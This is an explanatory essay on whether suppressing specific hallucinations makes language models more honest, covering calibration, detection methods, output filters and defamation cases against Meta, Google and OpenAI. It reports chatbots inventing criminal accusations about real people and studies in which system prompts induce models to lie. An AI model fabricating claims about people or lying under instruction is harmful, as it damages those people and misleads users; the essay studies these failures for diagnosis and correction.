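# Does suppressing particular falsehoods make a language model more honest, or only wrong in a different way?

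## Honesty, accuracy and calibration: what can change when a falsehood is suppressed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words before it. These programs sometimes produce fluent, confident statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers often learn that a model keeps producing a particular falsehood, such as one about a person or a medicine. They may suppress it by blocking the output, training the model against the answer, writing a correction into the model, or rewarding it for answering "I don't know".

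Accuracy is being right, calibration is knowing how likely one is to be right, and honesty is stating what one believes. Suppressing a falsehood can improve one of these while the others stay the same or get worse. A developer who no longer sees the false answer may overlook these differences and conclude that the model has become more truthful.

### How a model assigns probabilities to answers

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If the candidate tokens have logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of token i is

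pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The textbook's example has a vocabulary of four words and the prompt "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, so the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

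The probabilities always add up to 1, so taking probability away from one answer gives it to others. If a developer forbids "all" in the example and rescales what remains, "the" rises to 0.59, "your" to 0.26 and "that" to 0.15. "The" gains the most because it already had the most, regardless of whether it is a good continuation.

Training changes the logits by adjusting the network's internal weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty shrinks as p grows. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of responses and trains the model to produce the preferred one over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning,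 the model writes its own answers, and the training program scores them and makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Jurafsky and Martin describe one form that uses tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining uses only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Later training stages can add such labels, but only for answers that somebody scores. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, adjusting them for one question can shift the logits on others.

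### Errors, lies and "I don't know"

Suppose you ask a colleague when the last train home leaves. She believes it leaves at 23:10, but the timetable changed last week and it now leaves at 22:50. If she answers "23:10", she is honest but wrong. If she wants you out of the office early and answers "22:50", thinking she is making it up, she is being dishonest even though her answer is correct. If she has never seen the timetable, she can abstain by saying she doesn't know, which is different from refusing a request because it is harmful. But if she is confident that the train leaves at 23:10 and still answers "I don't know", she has misstated her own belief.

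Philosophers make the same distinction. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar must believe the statement is false, but it need not be false. The entry's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner lies to his interrogators by inventing a hiding place for his comrade, but the statement turns out to be true because the comrade is hiding there.

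Carrying this over to a program requires some account of what the program believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. The definition leaves open whether a model believes anything in the human sense. With it, the other terms follow:

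- A falsehood is any false statement the model makes, whatever the cause.
- An error is a falsehood that matches the model's belief, or a guess where the model has no stable belief.
- A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's belief.
- Honesty is agreement between the model's statements and its beliefs.

The philosophers' definition also requires an intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues include that requirement in their definition, but they build it into the test situations and do not check for it separately. A working definition for models can leave out intention, but it will then count some role-play and fiction as lying unless the tester excludes them.

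Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so it counts a wrong answer and an abstention the same way. OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for the newer one.

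None of these percentages measures honesty, because a wrong answer on SimpleQA may be a sincere error or a lie. Telling which requires comparing the answer with what the model believes.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard comparison with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without being very useful, for instance by giving the yearly average every morning. A language model's confidence may be what it states ("I'm 90% sure") or the softmax probability of its answer. Training can make calibration worse. The paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched its success rate after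 pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

### The birthday question

In May 2025 Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to give the day and month only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

By the definitions above, these are probably errors, not lies. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on detecting such cases, uses "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that contradict one another when a user repeats a question, and treats them as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Three tries provide only limited evidence. If the model had given one date a probability of 90%, three independent draws would all have differed from one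 another less than 3% of the time. It is still quite possible that the model mildly favoured one date, at 50%, say.

The clearer failure is in calibration. The question asked for a date only if the model knew it, so giving any date implied confidence, and the model was wrong each time.

Now suppose the model has no information about the birthday and guesses uniformly among 365 dates. Its chance of being right is 1/365, or about 0.274%. If a developer establishes that "3 July" is wrong and rules it out, the chance rises to 1/364, or about 0.275%. In general, ruling out k wrong dates leaves a chance of 1/(365 − k). A developer would have to rule out 355 dates to raise the chance to one in ten, which would take more work than looking up the birthday.

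The uniform guesser is also perfectly calibrated in the pretraining sense. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, and each date is right 1/365 of the time. It still produces a falsehood on 364 of every 365 tries, because it always answers with a specific date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a well-behaved finished model should be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense, putting its probability on "I don't know" even where the training text would have supplied a date. Calibration in the everyday sense, where a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right, is still worth having.

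Suppression can have a much larger effect when the model is not guessing uniformly. If a model gives 60% probability to one wrong date, 30% to the right one and 10% to everything else, ruling out the wrong date and rescaling raises the right one to 75%. If the second most likely answer were another wrong date instead, the model would produce that new falsehood 75% of the time. The result depends on the model's second most likely answer, which a developer who has seen only the top answer does not know.

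### What can follow suppression

When a developer suppresses "3 July" as the answer to the birthday question, the model has to produce something else. There are five main possibilities, and one model may show several of them on different tries.

1. The correct answer. Accuracy rises. Honesty is a further matter: if the model gives the right date to the exact question that the developer trained on, and 3 July whenever someone asks neutrally in other ways, then it is right and at odds with its own belief, like Sartre's prisoner.
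2. Abstention. The model answers that it doesn't know. Wrong answers fall and accuracy stays where it was. For a model that was guessing, this is the honest reply. For a model that still gives 3 July to every related question, it conceals a belief.
3. A substitute falsehood, meaning a different false answer to the same question, such as 15 June. The developer's check for "3 July" passes, and users are no better informed.
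4. Damaged text: broken sentences, endless repetition, or a reply that does not address the question. One risk factor is training that only pushes an answer down. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) notes that the usual objective for this has no lower bound and names no target. The training program can go on collecting credit for making an improbable answer still more improbable, while nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model's language.
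5. The same falsehood under another wording. The model writes "the third of July", or "the day before American Independence Day". Kalai and colleagues fixed the date format in their question, and they remark that one may expect more hallucinations where a fact has several possible phrasings. It also gives a suppressed claim more ways back.

Suppressing a falsehood may also change the model's answers about related claims, which share its subject, follow from it or depend on it. For example, the author's star sign and age on a given day follow from the birthday. If the model now gives the right birthday but the old star sign, its answers contradict each other. Suppression can also affect claims that only resemble the target, so that the model starts to abstain on other people's birthdays that it previously gave correctly. A test that repeats only the original question will miss these changes.

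### Two positions

Some people hope that a model penalised for enough confident mistakes will learn a general habit of not asserting what it does not know, even on questions it was not trained on. OpenAI's recommendation that graders penalise confident errors more heavily than expressions of uncertainty rests on a similar hope. To form this habit, the model needs some internal sign of when it is guessing, and Kalai and colleagues cite research that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity. Recognising its limits may even be easier for a model than answering correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, whereas a model that knows a little Māori has to work out how far to trust what it knows.

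Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is weaker support than it seems, because human graders recognise well-known misconceptions and mark them down. Those misconceptions would therefore decline whether the model had learned a general habit of avoiding falsehoods or only which particular ones to avoid.

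The rival view is that penalties teach a model only which strings of words to avoid. Because softmax probabilities sum to one, a penalty that lowers the probability of "3 July" must raise the total probability of other strings. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that penalizing an unlikely answer moves probability from the other unlikely answers to the one that was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a toy setting with no neural network and no language, which suggests that it comes from softmax itself. If the most likely remaining answer is another wrong date, the penalty makes the model more likely to give it. However, this analysis describes a single training step, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* warns that the effect need not persist over a whole run, particularly when the developer also rewards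 good answers.

Much of the disagreement depends on what else the training contains. A penalty on one false date doesn't show which answer would have been better. Penalties on thousands of invented dates, combined with credit for "I don't know", at least make it possible for the model to learn a general rule. Whether it learns that rule or just a longer list of answers to avoid is an empirical question, and the two views predict different results. Suppose a developer penalises false birthdays for a thousand obscure people and then asks about a thousand others. A model that has learned the rule will abstain on most of the new names and still give Einstein's birthday correctly. If it has learned only which answers to avoid, it will invent dates for the new names about as often as before.

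Even a clear result in favor of the habit would not settle whether the model is more honest. Lying requires contradicting a belief, and the new names only test what a model does when it has no belief to report.

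## Finding out why the model says the false thing

A model might answer "3 July" because its training text contained that date, or because it had no date and guessed. It might also guess even though its internal activations indicate that the answer is missing, or give a false date because someone's instructions reward one. Deleting the date has a different effect in each case. The table lists the test results that point to each cause and what to expect the model to say instead if a developer only deletes the answer. The last column is predicted from how each cause works, so a developer should check it on the model in question.

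| Cause | What the tests show | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception learned from the data | The same wrong answer in repeated samples, under rewording and in neutral conversations | The same claim in other words |
| A gap filled by guessing | Different answers on different tries | Another guess |
| A failure to act on an internal sign of not knowing | The model abstains when the prompt invites it to, or a probe on its activations flags the question | Another answer, because the lean towards answering remains |
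| A lie under instruction or pressure | The falsehood disappears when the question is neutral | Another misleading statement that serves the same instruction |

One falsehood can have two of these causes. For example, a model can arrive at a wrong date by guessing, and state it because it didn't use an internal sign that it was unsure.

### Neutral questions

The cheapest test is to open a fresh conversation, with no instructions and no reason to mislead, and ask the question in several plain ways. The experiments in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) show why this should come first. They used a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the user's question, to make models lie. Some prompts told the model to mislead. Others only gave it a motive, for instance by casting it as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. The measure of lying was

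P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

where "lying intent" means that the instruction or motive is in place. The formula counts every untrue answer, so it measures lying only on questions that the model can otherwise answer. Suppose a model tells the truth 90% of the time when asked neutrally and 30% of the time as a salesperson. The formula gives 70%, but some of those answers would have been wrong anyway.

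If the model stops stating the falsehood when the sales prompt is removed, correcting its knowledge doesn't address the cause. A model that can no longer write that a pill has no side effects can still falsely write that most doctors take it, because it is still instructed to sell the pill. At this stage, the developer only needs to know whether the model still states the falsehood when asked a neutral question. Pressing it to lie on purpose is a separate test of honesty.

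### Repeated samples and rewordings

If it does survive, the developer can ask the same question ten or more times in separate conversations. Scattered answers, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, point to guessing. Researchers automate this check with semantic entropy. A program groups the answers by meaning and computes

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Five identical answers give 0, and five answers that all differ give log 5, or about 1.6.

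Semantic entropy detects wrong answers that vary between samples but fails on those that stay the same. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples per question from four models and separated the errors that stayed the same every time from those that varied. They scored detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the stable ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly.

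Popular myths are an obvious source of stable errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a score of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, because models repeat the myths almost as consistently as the truth. But stable errors can have other sources. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. If most of these errors were widespread myths, the two models should share more of them, since they presumably learned from overlapping web text, although Llama's larger size may explain part of the gap. Tan and colleagues do not identify the cause. A developer can search the training text for the falsehood, or put the question to another company's model, since a shared error suggests that the data is the source.

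Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes agreement between sampled answers weaker evidence that the model believes them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with the reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights fixed. In all ten comparisons, across five mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks, reasoning raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem matched, by a median of 0.13. A model that is only guessing can therefore repeat the same wrong answer and appear to believe it. The effect may be smaller when the model is recalling a birthday rather than working out a problem, but sampling in both modes takes little extra work.

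Rewording a question tests whether the model can produce the right answer at all. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions reworded up to 30 times without added hints, and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Their classification of the errors stabilized after about ten rewordings. At least one variant produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had first got wrong. For 36%, no variant produced the right answer or any expression of doubt.

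Knowing whether any rewording of a question gets the right answer helps a developer choose a fix. When one did, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors they detected, compared with about 4% when none did. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the errors that rewording could not. But one right answer is a lenient standard, because a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in ten tries. On the typical question that met this standard, Gemma was right under only 17% of rewordings and Llama under 13%. A developer should therefore count how often the right answer appears.

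In the largest models, a wrong answer may mean that the model failed to retrieve a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, including reversed ones. For example, a model may state where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk club.

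GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. The standard for knowing a fact is strict, since a model that fails one question in four doesn't meet it, and developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. Deleting a wrong answer therefore has some chance of bringing up the right one if the fact is well documented, but if the question is about a private person's birthday, the next answer is probably another guess.

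### Facts that appear once in the training text

Some gaps are unavoidable, and Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about how many errors they cause, in a 2025 paper that *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. Imagine N training examples about birthdays. Each names a person and either gives the birthday or says that it is unknown. The text contains no mistakes, and no pattern links names to dates. The theorem uses four quantities:

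- err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, when people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them.
- sr, the singleton rate, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then δ is the difference between how often the model produces such responses and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

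With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof begins with the Good-Turing estimate, Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next example will be something new. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of someone mentioned only once. If you remove one sentence at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those last two, leaving no other sentence about that person. So about 20% of further sentences should be about people the text hasn't covered. The estimate is rough with only ten sentences and improves with more.

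The model has no information about the birthdays of those uncovered people. Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a judge that calls an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and they test the judge on an even mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. The judge does no better than chance on uncovered people, so its overall error rate is at least about half of sr. Another theorem in the paper shows that a model's rate of producing errors is at least twice its error rate as a judge, minus the terms for E and δ, so doubling half of sr gives the bound.

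With N = 10 million and a singleton rate of 20%, two million people appear exactly once. The 2/E term subtracts 0.5 percentage points from that rate and the √N term subtracts 4.2, so a model with δ = 0 must get at least 15.3% of its responses wrong. The paper also describes a calibrated learner that memorises every birthday in the text and guesses the rest. Its error rate would be at most about 20.4%. With only 100,000 examples, the √N term alone is 33 points, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate.

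The errors in this argument concern people whose birthdays never appear in the training data. Those whose birthdays appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the memorising learner gets all of them right. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model gave one particular date. It does imply that deleting a date barely changes the overall error rate, because everyone else's birthday is still missing. A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, which makes δ large enough to cancel it. Training that rewards abstention uses the same term, and so can the open-rubric scoring that the paper proposes, in which the question states the penalty for a wrong answer.

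Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation in simple word-pair models trained on film facts. Hallucinations rose from about 0% to 50% of the output as the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared once, went from 0% to 100%. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the singleton rate when a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration also rose. They then deliberately made T5-small, a small language model, overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in fine-tuning. Hallucinations fell by about 40% with little change in accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations instead. The experiments are better evidence for the theorem's general picture than for repetition as a remedy.

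### Signals inside the model

A model with no information about a birthday could still abstain if something inside it marked the question as one it cannot answer. Kim and colleagues found a hint of this from the models' behaviour alone. When they added an instruction inviting "I don't know", the share of initial errors with neither a right answer nor any expression of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, and the share in which the model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%. A single expression of doubt among all the variants was enough to count, so the models could abstain on these questions but may not have done so reliably.

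A more direct method is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. By 2023 several groups had found that probes were more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models were lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, re-examined this discrepancy in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In their illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe favours "no".

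The probes' advantage ranged from about one percentage point to more than 20, depending on the dataset. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was uncertain. The model was often confidently wrong while the probe was confidently right on only one of the three datasets, and the probe made many errors of its own on that dataset. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models had received none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

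When a probe contradicts an answer, that is a good reason to ask more neutral questions, but it doesn't prove that the model lied. Probes also work less well on stable errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.79 on stable ones.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each benchmark mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. KUQ's unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0's are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and MuSiQue's require several documents,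 one of which is missing.

The researchers read the logits just before the model writes its first token. They picked out 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and treated all others as answering tokens. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

Δ(x) = (highest logit of an answering token) − (highest logit of an abstaining token)

A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Under softmax, this made its top answering token exp(3.25), or about 26, times as probable as its top abstaining token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the full response answered or abstained.

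The definition also shows why blocking one answer may not make the model abstain. If a developer blocks the leading answering token, the margin falls only by the gap between that token and the next answering token. With a gap of 1, the margin drops from +3.25 to +2.25, and the model still leans towards answering.

AUROC here is the probability that a random answerable question has a larger margin than a random unanswerable one. It averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The activations therefore carry information about answerability, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Overconfidence is only part of the problem, because the models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions in the test set.

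Because these networks add up the outputs of their components, Nguyen and colleagues could look for the source of the margin in individual components. The components are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP sublayers, which process it at each position. They attached an adjustable gate to each promising component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training with pressure to close every gate, and separately with pressure to open every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the closing pressure, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed shut despite the opening pressure.

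The selected components made up a median of 5.2% of each model's total. Commitment-promoting ones tended to come earlier in the network and abstention-promoting ones later. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a lean towards answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. The label "abstention-promoting" needs care, because a gate can stay shut even for a component that raises the margin on both kinds of question. Amplifying these components by up to three times gives better evidence. This raised abstention in general and largely exchanged one mistake for the other, as unwarranted answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7% but unwarranted abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

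Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. The researchers trained a small separate network to predict from the components' contributions whether a question was answerable, and used its predictions to decide when to abstain. These decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than when using the sign of the margin alone, and unwarranted abstentions fell to 12.7%. A similar network that read other, randomly chosen components averaged 69.4%, barely better than the margin. But HaMI, an alternative detector that reads the full activations, averaged 79.2%, so much of the useful signal is available without isolating the circuit.

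The evidence on larger models is thin. The researchers repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B and tested the policy on two new benchmarks. The policy gained 6.3 points on average, but most of that came from Qwen; Gemma gained only 2.6 points on one benchmark and 1.0 on the other. These results show the method can work at 27 to 35 billion parameters, but not that the same circuit governs the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders usually can't read. Models that write out their reasoning first are also a problem for the margin, because their first token no longer shows whether they will end up answering.

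The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. Kalai's birthday has a correct answer even if the model hasn't learned it, so a detector trained on unsolved problems and missing documents might not flag the question. To diagnose that kind of falsehood, a developer would need to train a probe on ordinary factual questions that the same model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

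## Blocking the output and leaving the model unchanged

Diagnosis takes time, but a developer whose chatbot is accusing a real person of a crime will want to stop it the same day. The quickest way is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add a filter, a separate program that checks text for a listed name, phrase or topic and replaces any match with a fixed message.

A chatbot product is a chain of programs. One program takes the user's question, often adds instructions or search results, and passes everything to the model. Another displays the model's reply or reads it aloud. A developer can put a filter before the model to check questions, or after it to check replies. The simplest filters look for an exact string such as "3 July". Others use a second model trained to recognise a topic, which catches more wordings but makes its own mistakes.

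Both kinds of filter act only on text that passes through them. If the model gave "3 July" a probability of 60% before the developer installed the filter, it gives the same 60% afterwards. Someone who uses that model through an unfiltered voice app can still hear the date. A filter that looks for "3 July" also misses "the third of July", and one that checks only questions can let the false claim through whenever the user leaves out the listed name.

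The result also depends on what the program does after a match. If it shows a fixed message, the user doesn't get another falsehood in place of the blocked one. If it discards the reply and has the model generate another, the user gets the next most likely answer, which may be true or false. The program shows the fixed message whether or not the model has the right answer, so the message is neither an abstention by the model nor evidence that the model has become more honest.

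### Starbuck v. Meta

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. Most of the details come from his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), and no court tested them before the case ended.

Starbuck alleges that in August 2024 Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, generated claims that he was at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had an arrest record. He says that he was at home in Tennessee that day and has never been arrested. He complained to Meta at once, publicly and through a lawyer. Later that month Meta's lawyer replied that the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and considered the matter closed. In December the chatbot was still repeating the riot claim and adding that photos and videos showed him there.

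By about 11 April 2025, the chatbot on Meta AI's website answered written questions about Starbuck only by apologizing that it couldn't help with the request. But that month, Starbuck also asked it who had received credit for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply. The chatbot named him, and in its next reply said he had taken part in the riot. Both replies contained his name, so if the block was already in place, it probably checked questions but not replies. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Starbuck described a similar gap. He said Meta had blacklisted his name but still showed it in news stories, and users could then ask for more about him.

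The falsehoods also came back in the voice feature of Meta's apps. A colleague heard some of them there around 21 April, and Starbuck then recorded his own conversation with the feature. It repeated the riot claim and added that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and had promoted Holocaust denial. When he asked whether he was fit to be around children, it suggested that the authorities consider removing his parental rights. That answer is weaker evidence, because he had invited the chatbot to build on what it had already said.

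The complaint doesn't show that blocking the written claims made the spoken ones worse. Meta launched the voice feature in September 2024, months before the refusals that Starbuck documents, and he first tried it in April 2025. The spoken accusations also resemble earlier written ones. His lawyer's letter of August 2024 quotes written replies that said he had been charged with disorderly conduct and linked him to Nick Fuentes, whom the chatbot described as a Holocaust denier. The simplest explanation is that the model had made these associations all along and that the block never covered speech. But Meta had released new models in the meantime, and the complaint doesn't identify which one the voice feature used.

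Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised on X and conceded that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem". Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Starbuck agreed to advise the company on bias in its AI, and that Meta declined to comment on any financial terms. Their joint statement credits Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy, but Duffy's report contains no test results to support this.

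### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck sued Google in the same court in October 2025, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss. At this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, so Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, assumed for the motion that Starbuck's allegations were true and expressly did not endorse them.

Starbuck alleges that he first alerted Google in December 2023, when its Bard chatbot tied him to a white supremacist, whom Claims Journal (2026) names as Richard Spencer. He complained again in February 2024, and Google's legal department received written notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made after that, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Four are claims that he was at the Capitol riot. Many others are accusations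 of sexual misconduct whose details kept changing, involving at least eight women on one day and several women in the music industry on another. Some accusations appear only once, such as that he falsely claimed military service or shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

The opinion does not show that Google suppressed any accusations on the list or that new ones replaced them. Neither side gave the court the notices, so Adams did not know which false statements, if any, the notices identified. The opinion describes no filter or retraining by Google, and Starbuck himself alleges that the company did nothing. Adams also uses "Google AI" for several products, so the statements may come from different models.

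The list shows how little a narrow filter might achieve. If Google had blocked every reply that connected Starbuck with the riot, it would have stopped four of the 22 statements. A filter on his name might have stopped all 22, but also every true statement about him.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output, which allegedly said that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him and that the chatbot was deliberately biased against him. Google objected that Starbuck calls its AI unreliable and then relies on it. Adams let both allegations stand because it was at least possible that they were accurate. A developer investigating such a complaint should check server logs instead, since a model can invent a number of users.

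### Blocking and correcting under European law

A dispute over ChatGPT raises the question of whether blocking a falsehood counts as correcting it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure.

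According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI said it could not correct the complainant's date of birth. OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but this would block all information about him. Filtering out only the wrong date would have preserved the rest, but a model that doesn't have the right date may give another wrong one.

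The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, in which ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The crimes were made up, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. noyb wants the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about him.

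ChatGPT stopped producing the murder story after OpenAI added web search. Search also leaves the weights unchanged, but it adds results to the text the model reads, so the model can give facts from them instead. OpenAI credits search with improving accuracy, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Starbuck's complaint against Meta includes a case where this worked well. ChatGPT cited public sources, answered that no credible evidence placed him at the Capitol, and traced the claim to Meta's chatbot.

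It is harder to tell how much search helped Holmen. The Decoder could not reproduce the murder story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that earlier prompts in his conversation might have influenced the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often the older version produced the story. DLN News (2025) reports that a couple of later searches for his name produced different hallucinations that did not mention murders. This is a small sample, but it suggests that substitute falsehoods remained possible.

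noyb maintains that hiding a falsehood does not rectify it. As noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) puts the argument, the GDPR covers data that a company processes internally as well as data that it shows to users, and after a block the false information is still in the system.

How well this argument fits depends on why the model gives the false answer. If the model learned a wrong birthday from its training text, it contains an error that a filter leaves in place, but a model that guesses may have no wrong date stored. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* makes a similar point, that chatbots can produce false information about people without having stored it. In that case there is no record to correct, but the model will guess again whenever a question gets around the filter. Developers can also retrain the model or edit particular facts in its weights, although the article states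 that they can only forbid certain answers or topics.

Both complaints have moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb's case pages listed the Norwegian one as pending in about November 2026 and the Austrian one (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*) as pending in about December 2025. European regulators have issued few final decisions on chatbots. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. At that point, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counted no other final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The same article lists output filtering among the safeguards that Meta adopted after talks with the Irish commission about training on users' public posts. Regulators may therefore see some value in filters, although those talks did not concern the right to correct a false statement.

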